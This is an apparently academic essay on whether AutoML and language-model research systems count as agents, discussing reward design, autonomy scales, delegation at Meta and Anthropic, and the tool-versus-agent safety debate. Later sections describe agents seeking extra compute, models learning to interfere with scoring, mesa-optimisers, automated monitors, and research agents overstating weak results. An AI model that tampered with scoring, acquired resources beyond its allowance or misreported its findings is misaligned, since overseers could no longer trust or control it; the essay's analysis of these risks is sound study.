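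That stage divides a long run into windows, each of which ends when an experiment returns a result. All the model's outputs in a window share one reward. The reward is −1 if the model's code causes an error and −0.6 if there is no such error but nothing to score. Otherwise it is −0.4 for a result below medal standard, 1 for a bronze or silver medal, and 2 for a gold medal. From the second valid result on, the reward goes up by 0.2 if the result is better than the previous one and down by 0.2 if it is worse.

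Within a window, MLExpert passes the test. Looking at the data brings no reward itself, but it changes the input the model has when writing the code, and the reward for the experiment then makes the model more likely to look at the data next time. Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts, learns in the same way.

MLExpert's reinforcement learning does not, however, reward the model for planning across windows. Suppose the model spends its first experiment measuring how noisy the validation scores are and submits nothing, for which it receives a reward of −0.6. It then uses what it found to win a gold medal in the second experiment, for a reward of 2. Training makes the outputs in the second window more likely and those in the first less likely, even though the first made the second possible. Across whole experiments, the training is therefore about as short-sighted as an ordinary Bayesian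 optimiser. The model may still plan several experiments ahead, since it could have learned to do so from the runs it imitated.

A reward for the whole run would also credit the first experiment. Du and colleagues tried two such methods, both starting from the same imitation-trained model, and the medal rates were 56.1% and 60.6%, slightly below the model's earlier 62.1%. The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each of the 22 competitions, in which case the smaller gap is a single medal. Whole-run rewards can still work in other settings. Du and colleagues mention another system, SandMLE, that uses them on very small artificial tasks, where each run takes little enough compute to repeat many times. A system of that kind would pass Butlin's test more clearly than MLExpert does, even if it won fewer medals.

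MLExpert is one of many language models with such training. Du and colleagues cite systems that learn from the results of their own actions to search for information or use websites. A language model could therefore satisfy the learning test before anyone asked it to design a network. Butlin's objection applies to one way of training language models, and one cannot tell from the autoresearch loop whether its model was trained that way.

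### Whether the stated reason drives the choice

A Bayesian optimiser's calculation determines which trial it picks, but a language model's statement that fewer layers will allow more training steps is not guaranteed to influence the script it then writes. This hardly matters for Dennett, as long as the statement helps an observer predict the script, but it matters a great deal on the standard theory of action, which requires a reason to cause the action and not just accompany it.

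The model's stated reason could affect the script because the model writes the reason first and produces each word based on the words before it. The prompt that Ferreira and colleagues used asks for the description and then the script, with no text before them, and they switched off Qwen3.5's option to reason at length before it answers. Someone could test for an effect by replacing the description with a different one, for example that more layers will help, letting the model continue from there and checking whether the script changes to match. Ferreira and colleagues were comparing scores and did not run such a test. Even if the script did change to match, the test would not show why the model wrote the original description, which might have been common advice unrelated to the results in the prompt.

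Having a reason to run an experiment also includes expecting it to help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the company Autolab AI, measured how accurate such expectations are in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight Kaggle tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and the actual outcomes explained 49% of the variation in its predictions. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 76% and 38%. All five models underestimated large effects. When the score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

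The strongest models can therefore make useful predictions about an experiment that nobody has run, even when the only earlier result they have for the task is the current score. A Gaussian process cannot, because it starts each new task with only the assumptions in its kernel. The language models' ability to do this probably satisfies Davoody Beni's condition that an agent can model how its possible actions would turn out. But Bansal and colleagues asked for the predictions in a separate prompt, and autoresearch does not require the model to make predictions or to choose the experiment with the best predicted result.

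Au and colleagues came closer to testing what drives these systems' choices. They planted a misleading analysis of the data in the prompts for AIDE and ML-Master and looked for its effects on the code. As judged by another language model, AIDE's model acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected the choice of input variables in only 5%. The scores did not change consistently. Au and colleagues conclude that these agents do not make meaningful use of data analysis in their decisions.

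That conclusion needs some care because the standard instructions in such systems tell the model not to do this sort of analysis, so a model that ignored the planted analysis may only have been following instructions. The planted analysis was also wrong, and a good engineer might have ignored it too. The experiment used GPT-5-mini, which is much weaker than the models Bansal and colleagues tested. A better test would be to plant a correct and useful finding, such as that one column of the data is corrupt, and check whether the next script drops that column.

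## How much these systems decide without people

An engineer who starts autoresearch leaves more decisions to the system than one who starts random search. A yes-or-no account of agency can reflect that difference only if it classes autoresearch as an agent and random search as a non-agent. Some philosophers therefore treat agency as a matter of degree, with several dimensions that can vary separately.

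### Five dimensions and four

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, places a system on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

A system has minimal goal-directedness if crediting it with goals helps to predict, understand or control what it does, which is close to Dennett's standard. The higher level of goal-directedness requires a system to represent how valuable the possible outcomes are, represent separately which actions lead to them, and combine the two into an expected value for each action. A system has minimal autonomy if it can start behaving without somebody activating it, and has more autonomy if its behaviour depends more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without a person in between. Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, an idea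 Dung takes from Butlin, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

These dimensions help compare two systems that earlier tests ranked in opposite orders. A Gaussian-process optimiser has the higher kind of goal-directedness, but it doesn't score on planning because it ordinarily plans only one trial ahead. MetaQNN, which builds a network layer by layer, does score on planning, but it stores only the values of actions, which Dung calls habitual control and ranks lower. Dung counts one system as having more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and ahead on at least one, so neither of these two has more agency overall.

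Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents by four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. These are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They leave out acting for reasons, since they do not require an AI agent to have mental states like a person's. The autonomy scale adapts the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars, and runs from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. Goal complexity rises from one goal pursued fairly directly to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle.

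| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A hyperparameter optimiser would probably score close to AlphaGo on efficacy and goal complexity, but its autonomy is harder to rate. Level 1 is for a system that automates a single task while people directly oversee the rest, which seems to describe an optimiser within a machine learning project. But AlphaGo also has a single task and gets a 3, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat a game of Go as the whole job. If choosing trials were the whole job, the optimiser would deserve at least a 3 too.

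### Whether a profile can replace a threshold

Dung prefers a profile mainly because it is more informative. If virtually all animals and AI systems count as agents, or only humans do, the term cannot be used to describe how a cat differs from a chess program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators risk applying the same standards to very different systems, which would burden some needlessly and leave others with too little oversight.

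A defender of a threshold can point out that both accounts keep one. Dung imagines a robot that selects its movements entirely at random. It could run unaided and affect its surroundings, but it would not be an agent because it has no goal. The draws in random search are much like this robot's movements, although the program does keep the best result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that an entity with no goal is not an agent. Degrees of agency therefore make sense only for systems that have a goal, just as degrees of health make sense for a patient but not for a stone.

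The dispute is mostly about what the threshold should be. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a norm of its own, so a tuning job would not qualify however much planning or efficacy it showed. The two profile accounts place something similar at the upper end of a scale. Dung counts the ability to develop goals that the designer did not supply as part of high autonomy, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to generate goals at the top level of goal complexity. I think the profiles describe the differences between AutoML systems better. They do not show that Barandiaran and colleagues chose the wrong threshold.

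### Who makes each decision

Most AutoML systems take over only a few of the many decisions in a machine learning project. *AgentX* (2026), a report on a system that improves recommendations in the Kuaishou app, sorts the newer systems that use language models into three levels of automation. In pipeline automation, the model fills in a workflow whose task and overall solution space people have largely specified. In experimental automation, it rewrites code, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next, as AIDE does. In research automation, it also helps formulate the problem and the hypotheses. The report's example is the AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them.

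The table shows who usually makes each decision.

| Decision | Random search | Bayesian optimisation | Architecture search | Dynamic configuration | Language-model research system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | People | People | People | People | Usually people |
| Data | People | People | People | People | People supply it, and the model often decides how to prepare it |
| Metric | People | People | People | People | Usually people |
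| Search space | People | People | People, or a language model in AgentNAS | People | The model, within rules that people set |
| Next trial | A random draw | Surrogate and acquisition function | Controller, mutation or gradient | A learned policy changes settings during a run | The model, sometimes with a fixed search rule |
| Stopping | People set a budget | People set a budget, sometimes with a stopping rule | People set a budget | People set the length of the run | People set a limit, and the model may finish early |
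| Deployment | People | People | People | People | Usually people |

In both random search and Bayesian optimisation, the engineer lets the software choose the next trial. The two methods differ only in how the software makes that choice. The amount of delegation therefore cannot explain why a Bayesian optimiser is the better candidate for agency.

Language models take over the search space and some of the work on data, but the top and bottom rows change less than the word "autonomous" suggests. AgentX, for example, turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks. According to its report, the system autonomously generates, implements and evaluates experiments, but a person supplies the aim, and people help filter the proposals and review launches. Lindauer's view that people must decide what to develop and why still fairly describes nearly all these systems.

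Developers seldom check how good the delegated decisions are. *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines* (Du, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 AutoML systems that use language models or other agents for several stages of a project. Developers judged all 23 mainly by the performance of the final model. None reported a systematic, quantitative measure of how good the decisions at each stage were, or examined in their evaluations what would have happened under a different decision.

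The count of zero depends partly on a strict definition. Twenty of the systems had some intermediate check, such as a pass-or-fail test, an experiment that removed one component, or a score that guided the search. One of them gives its intermediate steps up to 100 points. Du and colleagues exclude such scores because they mostly predict the final result and do not assess whether a decision was sound in its own right. They were also proposing software to fill this gap, and they do not claim that their sample is exhaustive. The distinction still matters because a system that leaks validation answers into training can get an excellent final score from a terrible decision, and a sensible experiment can fail.

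### When the model runs the search

In AIDE, the language model writes the code while a fixed rule decides which earlier program to work on. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested whether strong models still need such rules. A harness is the program that prompts a language model, runs its code and organises its work. Most of their tests used GLM 5.2, an open model, on Kaggle competitions, with one graphics processor and the same time limit for every method.

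The study first tested a model that could only return a script as text and receive the error message if it crashed. Letting the model read files, run code and debug for itself produced by far the largest improvement. The study then chained these sessions together for 24 hours under four search rules. One rule always built on the latest solution, another built on the best, a third balanced building on high-scoring solutions with trying ones it had seldom visited, and the fourth started afresh each time. The choice of rule made little difference. The largest gap in average rank was 2.7 percentile points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

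Finally, they removed the search rule. In this version, called Malena, a single session lasts the full 24 hours, and the model decides what to try, when to abandon it and which result to submit. Malena won medals more often than any of the four rules. In a wider comparison on 30 competitions, it won medals in 62.5% of cases, while the best published system they tested won them in 47.1%. Adding more agents didn't help. On a smaller set of 14 competitions, Malena's medal rate was 55.7%, compared with 52.4% for three copies running in parallel and 33.3% for three copies that could send one another messages.

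According to the records of these runs, Malena typically wrote one general program and spent the rest of the session varying its parts. It tried comparatively rare techniques, then shifted towards combining models and other ways of raising the score as the deadline approached. This may be why the rules were unnecessary. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the elaborate systems did better on average, so weaker models may still benefit from having part of the search decided for them.

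This is good evidence that a strong model can make the "next trial" decision at least as well as the usual rules. It isn't evidence about the rows above, because Kaggle had already supplied the problem, data and metric. Malena's independence is also limited, because the harness prompts the model to keep working whenever it ends its turn before time is up. Dung says that ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it acts only after a prompt, and Malena would also have trouble meeting that criterion. But a few lines of code can send the prompts automatically, so being able to start without a prompt seems a poor measure of agency.

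### What engineers still steered at Meta

A live product has no Kaggle organiser to set the metric. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a system at Meta that improves the model for ranking search-bar suggestions. Claude Opus 4.8 looks for ideas in the code and the research literature, picks seven changes at a time and writes the code for each. The system trains the seven versions alongside an eighth run that measures random variation. It keeps a change only if its score beats the eighth run's score by a set margin.

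Over 31 days, the system completed 1,097 trials and accepted 325 changes. In an online test, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points) but also made the page load more slowly. Some of the accepted changes, including the two that contributed most, adjusted training settings. Others altered the network, for example by adding a learned gate to the output of its attention layers. The team had not tried several of these network changes before.

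Li and colleagues also list what people did while developing the system. Engineers suggested ideas when progress stalled. They redirected the first version towards changes in architecture after eight attempts in a row to tune the training algorithm had failed. They tightened the training constraints to keep the results usable in the product, and replaced the metric after finding that the old one rewarded the model for trivially easy click predictions. The loop kept running throughout, because each instruction took effect at the next round.

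This account makes the division of labour unusually clear, but not completely. One structural change credited to the system included a transformer for content embeddings, but an engineer had at some point directed the system towards that kind of component. The system may have worked out how to use it, but the idea could have come from a person.

Li and colleagues conclude that the design of the loop matters as much as the strength of the model, which seems to contradict Brilliantov and colleagues. But Li and colleagues tested only one model, so they could not compare the two effects. Their loop also includes things that Brilliantov and colleagues did not vary, most importantly the choice of metric. A strong model may well need little help with searching but a lot of help with choosing what to search for.

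They call the system "a productive tool" and give the intellectual credit to the people who built the loop. But credit is a separate question from agency. A research assistant can still be an agent when the head of the laboratory gets most of the credit for an experiment.

### Six days with an open question

Research usually has no single number to improve, so somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether language models could do this. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the agent's paper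 as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their initial hypotheses closely resembled those of the human researchers, but they rejected these hypotheses using small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with time to spare and less than half the model budget spent, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

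The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. There were also only two papers. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding program, reproduced nearly all the failures, so the harness used in the first run was probably not their main cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which might do better.

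Blind review has produced a more favourable result. Kirgis and colleagues recount that three papers by the second version of the AI Scientist went through double-blind review at a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Workshops are easier to get into than main conferences, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, the AI Scientist produced the whole paper, including the experiments, and blind reviewers had no reason to mark it down for being the work of a machine.

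The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had far more freedom than any hyperparameter optimiser. They could choose the hypotheses, data and methods, and decide when the work was finished. They used this freedom poorly, especially when deciding whether to continue. In Dung's terms, working for six days without help suggests considerable autonomy, but failing to use the remaining time suggests limited planning. A single score for how agentic the system is would not show this difference.

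### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure how much work a whole company delegates to AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, people do the work without AI. At level 3, AI collaborates with people under their close direction. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, a system identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with nobody involved.

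By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported the same 26%, but "drives" overstates Claude's role, since the work starts with a person's prompt and continues under supervision.

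Anthropic compiled the index itself from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. A model that rates Claude's work may share Claude's blind spots, and a message about a task may leave out how much a person corrected the work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which could eventually provide a check. For now, the rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only measurement error, but the exact share deserves little weight.

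Even an accurate index would not show why the share rose. Claude may have become better at completing tasks. Staff may also have begun to write shorter prompts and check the results less closely. Either change could move a task from level 3 to level 4.

### More agency or less checking

Suppose an engineer approves every trial that a Bayesian optimiser proposes, then stops reviewing them after a month. The optimiser still runs the same code and would make the same choices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would probably give it a higher level of autonomy, because they hold that autonomy can increase only if people direct or oversee the system less often or less strongly. Dung's definition concerns what a system can do on its own, so by that definition the optimiser's autonomy has not changed.

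Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measure is useful to a regulator, since an unwatched system can do more damage before anyone notices. It is awkward as a measure of agency, because the optimiser would gain agency merely when an engineer stopped watching it.

Delegation can still matter to agency indirectly, because it gives a system the chance to exercise abilities that it may or may not have. Butlin requires an agent to learn from the effects of its own choices. If the engineer replaced every proposal with her own, the scores would show the effects of her choices, and the system could not learn in this way. A system also needs some freedom before anyone can see whether it would notice a dead end or change its plan.

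The better experiments hold either the model's ability or its freedom fixed. Brilliantov and colleagues kept the same model and removed the rules that had organised its search. Performance did not fall, so the model could evidently organise the search itself. Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents a lot of freedom, and the results showed that the agents lacked some abilities. Anthropic's index holds neither fixed, because both the models and the staff's habits changed between February and August.

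Automated systems can make up for some of the checking that people no longer do. According to Mint, Anthropic says that all its agents' actions pass through an automated monitor before they take effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Staff also see other work when they supervise their own tasks. If Anthropic published how often these staff rejected or substantially changed Claude's work, and whether that rate fell while they were still checking as carefully, it would be much easier to distinguish improvements in Claude's ability from increases in staff's trust in it.

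## What follows if they are tools, and if they are agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the difference between a tool and an agent matters for safety. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, which studied the danger that a highly capable AI might pursue goals harmful to people. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that an agent with general intelligence would be dangerous, but thought that nobody needed to build one. If he was right, an AutoML system is less worrying if it counts as a tool than if it counts as an agent. Two later writers, Gwern Branwen and Eric Drexler, used AutoML as evidence in this debate and drew nearly opposite conclusions.

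### Reporting an answer and acting on it

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Gwern's reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Karnofsky's definition, in which both an agent and a tool first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows its user the calculation, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives.

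For this to make AI safer, programmers must be able to separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky thought they could do so in nearly all modern software. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its best answers with their scores. Displaying the answer must also be nearly as useful as taking the action, or people will have a reason to build the agent anyway.

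A Bayesian optimiser's proposals are easy to separate from their execution, because one part of the program calculates the next trial and another launches it. An engineer could have the program print each proposal and wait for her approval. But in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, TPE, a Bayesian optimiser, averaged 317 trials in 24 hours of training. At that rate, she would have to approve a trial about every four and a half minutes, and she would rarely know enough to reject one.

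Engineers let the optimiser launch its own trials, which makes it an agent by Karnofsky's definition. This adds little danger, because it can only train other models. When the search ends, it is a tool again, because it returns a configuration that people can ignore.

The distinction matters more for a language model that writes code, because a person who reads a script before running it can catch a command that deletes files. But such checks also limit the model's performance, since Brilliantov and colleagues' model did far better when it could run its own code. Their result is evidence that a model is considerably more useful when it can act than when it can only display an answer.

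### Choosing data and settings as a kind of action

Gwern gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to displace tools. The economic reason is that people are slow. If human review takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions. People may also become worse at checking programs as the programs improve. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people chose most of the moves at first, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games, including mistakes as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

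The technical reason relies on AutoML. Training a good model requires choosing the data, computing time, learning rate and architecture. Gwern treats these choices as actions, and cites Zoph and Le's controller and MetaQNN among dozens of examples. A system that is good at choosing actions should make these choices well, and so become more intelligent than one that only predicts from the data it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can refrain from any other action. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain.

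Gwern's conclusion is plausible if "agent" means anything that uses information to choose what to do next. One of Gwern's examples is a customer who looks at two queues and joins the shorter one, which greatly reduces the longest expected wait compared with picking a queue at random. TPE is also an agent by this definition, but the claim is then only that adaptive methods beat fixed ones, and many adaptive methods are harmless. A better rule for choosing learning rates does not by itself produce the kind of agent that worried Karnofsky.

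The proof also compares the best each system could eventually do, rather than what it will do in a limited time. A language model that edits the training script can make every change that TPE can, along with countless other changes. Yet in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, classical methods were about four times faster at reaching the score that Qwen3.5 achieved by editing code. The smallest version of Qwen3.5, which made no progress by editing code, did about as well as TPE when it worked with CMA-ES on the 14 fixed hyperparameters.

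Results with stronger models are more favourable to Gwern's view. Systems running on Claude Opus 5 easily beat TPE in Chen and colleagues' tests, and Brilliantov and colleagues' model did better without a search rule than with one. Extra options seem to help only when a system is good enough to choose among them.

### Automation without a single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that AI will automate AI research, but denies that this requires a general agent. He argues that research consists of many tasks, and that advances in AI should gradually make it possible to automate each one. Better AI would then speed up the work that produces still better AI. This would happen across many separate programs and teams, as in research today, without any single program rewriting itself. His evidence includes automated searches for hyperparameters, network architectures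 and new forms of gradient descent.

Drexler calls these programs services. He argues that if services can together build any AI application on request, people have little to gain from a self-improving general agent, which would be harder to build and riskier. He concedes that curiosity will lead some people to try building one, that the services would make this easier, and that no clear line separates a safe service from an unsafe agent.

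Systems built since 2019 support only part of Drexler's account. At that time people still had to define the search spaces, and he expected this to depend on human insight for some time. Seven years later, AgentNAS used a language model to define them. Drexler also expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, which is roughly what the engineers at Meta did.

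Drexler imagined many specialised components, whereas recent systems often use one general model for nearly every job. In Malena, Brilliantov and colleagues' system without a search rule, a single session runs the whole search. This is closer to a single broad agent than Drexler's account suggests, although each session has a fixed task and ends after 24 hours.

### Fourteen numbers and a command line

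Many fears about AI agents rest on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised. Computing power, money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with almost any goal will tend to seek them. AutoML systems optimise, and some are very good at it, so one might expect them to seek these things too.

This does not follow for an optimiser that can only set the 14 numbers in Ferreira and colleagues' search space. No combination of them adds a second processor or extends the 24 hours, and a better optimiser would still be limited to the same combinations. It can choose a larger batch, which uses more of the processor's memory and is the closest it comes to acquiring resources, but the penalty for running out of memory discourages even that.

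Suppose the engineer adds a fifteenth number, the number of processors, from one to eight. With invented figures, each doubling lowers the validation loss by 0.005, so TPE will soon favour eight. The engineer then adds a charge of 0.003 to the loss for each processor after the first:

| Processors | Reduction in loss | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
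| 4 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.021 | −0.006 |

With this option added, TPE will favour two processors. It selects processors and a good learning rate for the same reason, because both improve the score, and it stops adding processors when they no longer do. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, a word for the way plants grow towards light, and distinguishes them from an agent's will. Adding one option led TPE to acquire computing power without making it any more of an agent.

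A system that edits code and runs commands has many more options. Its scripts could start extra processes or use other machines on the network unless an engineer has blocked them. To seek more computing power as a means to its goal, the system must also predict that the extra power would help and choose on that basis. A language model can easily make this prediction because its training text includes plenty about the benefits of more computing power.

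Drexler replies that a system with a bounded task, such as one with a deadline, need not seek resources or try to preserve itself, however intelligent it is. He relies on Bostrom's own claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, including a bounded one. He adds that optimising a system for a task removes whatever does not serve the task, which leaves its components no spare time for planning world domination.

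This is a good reason to doubt that a tuning program would try to survive past its deadline, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would seek computing power before then. A second processor gained in the second hour of a 24-hour search is useful for the other 22. For systems that can run commands, restricting what they can access is therefore a more dependable safeguard than a deadline.

### Interference with the scoring

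Some language-model systems have raised their scores by interfering with the scoring. A system can do this without goals of its own if it has an option that affects the score and a process that favours better scores. TPE, for example, would favour an option that leaked the validation answers into training, and its only goal is the low loss that the engineer specified.

Unlike TPE, a language model gets its instructions in words, so it can usually work out that the engineer wants a better model as well as a better score. If it interferes with the scoring anyway, ignorance of her purpose is a poor explanation. But if its training rewarded high scores on thousands of tasks, and interference worked on some of them, the model may have learned to interfere whenever it can. On Butlin's account, the interference could then be an action, since the model learned it from the effects of its outputs,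 though it would still serve a score that people chose. Interference is still a serious problem, because the engineer can no longer rely on the measure she uses to judge the system.

### The search and the thing it finds

A harmless search can still produce a harmful model. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) helps to explain why by distinguishing two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A selection process can produce many candidates, measure how good each one is and keep the best. A control process acts within a single course of events and has to choose without trying the alternatives first. A guided missile is an example of control, because it cannot fly several paths and then choose the best.

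Hyperparameter search is mostly selection, since the optimiser can train a poor configuration and then go back to a better one. A learned policy that changes the learning rate during training performs control, because each change has a lasting effect. Animals and people also have to control what they do as events unfold, which may be why such a policy seems more like an agent than random search does. A Bayesian optimiser does some of both, because it selects among configurations but cannot recover the part of its budget it used on a bad one.

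Selection can also produce a controller. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues call the process that searches for a model the base optimiser. The standard example is gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. The model it finds might only label pictures, or it might itself be an optimiser, which they define as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser and warn that its objective may differ from the base optimiser's. For example, natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet people use contraception.

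AutoML adds another search around gradient descent. An optimiser that chooses 14 numbers could tune the training of a robot that plans its own movements. An assessment of the optimiser alone would miss the more important risk, because the optimiser would have no way to seek resources but the robot might have many.

### A learning rule that no person wrote

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, published an example in *Nature*. In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how a system changes after it acts and receives a reward. The Q-learning formula in MetaQNN is one such rule, and researchers worked out most of the others by hand over many years. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had already asked whether software could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function, which predicts future reward.

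The 2025 system, DiscoRL, represents the update rule as a neural network called the meta-network. Each learner plays a game and makes predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. The meta-network uses those predictions and the rewards to define the loss that the learner is trained to reduce. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the learners follow a random rule at first.

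Many learners, each in its own environment, use the same meta-network. DiscoRL estimates how well they perform, calculates how slight changes to the meta-network would improve their performance, and adjusts it accordingly. In simplified form, with $\theta$ for a learner's weights and $\eta$ for the meta-network's,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

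where $L_\eta$ is the loss that the meta-network defines, $J$ is the learner's performance after the update, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes.

A toy example shows how this can produce a rule that nobody would think to write. A learner has one weight, which always starts at 0 and works best at 1, so its performance is $-(\theta'-1)^2$. The rule has one number, $\eta$, and defines the loss as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\eta)^2$, which pulls the weight towards $\eta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner moves halfway there in one update. With $\beta = 1$, the search goes like this:

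| Adjustments to the rule | $\eta$ | Learner's weight after its update | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Many | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The finished rule uses 2 as its target, although the best weight is 1, because half a step towards 2 ends at 1. In DiscoRL, the predictions also acquired meanings that nobody had assigned. Some came to indicate upcoming large rewards, and others how random the learner's choices would soon be.

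Oh and colleagues discovered a rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They used it unchanged to train learners in two unfamiliar collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the discovery process to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that its rules improved with more numerous, varied and complex environments.

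These results show that automated discovery can work, but not that this is the best way to do it. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the different methods of discovery.

It is doubtful whether the discovery process is an agent. Like DARTS, it makes many small adjustments rather than choosing between separate candidates. It does not predict how a very different rule would perform, so it probably fails Davoody Beni's condition. But it would arrive at a different rule if updates affected the learners differently, so it may pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test.

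The learners have a stronger claim to agency, because they learn to choose moves for the sake of later rewards. The rule falls somewhere in between. It resembles a learned policy for changing the learning rate, since the discovery process shaped it according to how its updates affected the learners. So a process that may not be an agent can produce a rule that trains agents. Agents can also make things that are not agents, as when engineers design pocket calculators.

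### Who answers for the result

In the earlier hospital example, a search for accuracy returned a model that called everybody healthy. Suppose the hospital uses that model and a patient dies. The optimiser is a minimal agent by some standards, but that does not mean it shares the blame. A dog is an agent too, and if it bites a postman, people blame the owner who left the gate open. The optimiser could not have known that patients existed. The engineer chose accuracy as the objective, and somebody at the hospital approved the model without checking how many cases it found.

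Developers would have a poor excuse for a model's failure if they said that nobody had designed it by hand. Nobody sets the weights of an ordinary neural network by hand either, and this has never been a good reason to excuse its developers. With AutoML, developers leave a few more choices, such as the number of layers, to a procedure, but they still choose the procedure and can test what it produces. For example, they can use fresh data to check for overtuning, which is a known risk. If a failure was unforeseeable, the developers may not deserve blame, but they could still owe the people affected an explanation and compensation.

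In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue, more radically, that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, partly by holding them accountable. They deny that it is a property a system can have, or have more of than another system. They use a framework from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman with two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers others' praise and blame, the right to act in certain ways, and duties.

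On this analysis, Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent includes the first two kinds of flexibility but not accountability. An optimiser that fits their definition would do badly by the anthropologists' standard, because it does not anticipate anyone's reaction, receives no praise and has no duties. Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether it could truly answer for what it did, and whether they would expect it to return a gift. A language model can produce an explanation, but Timaite and Castelle point out that such explanations may have little to do with what caused the original output.

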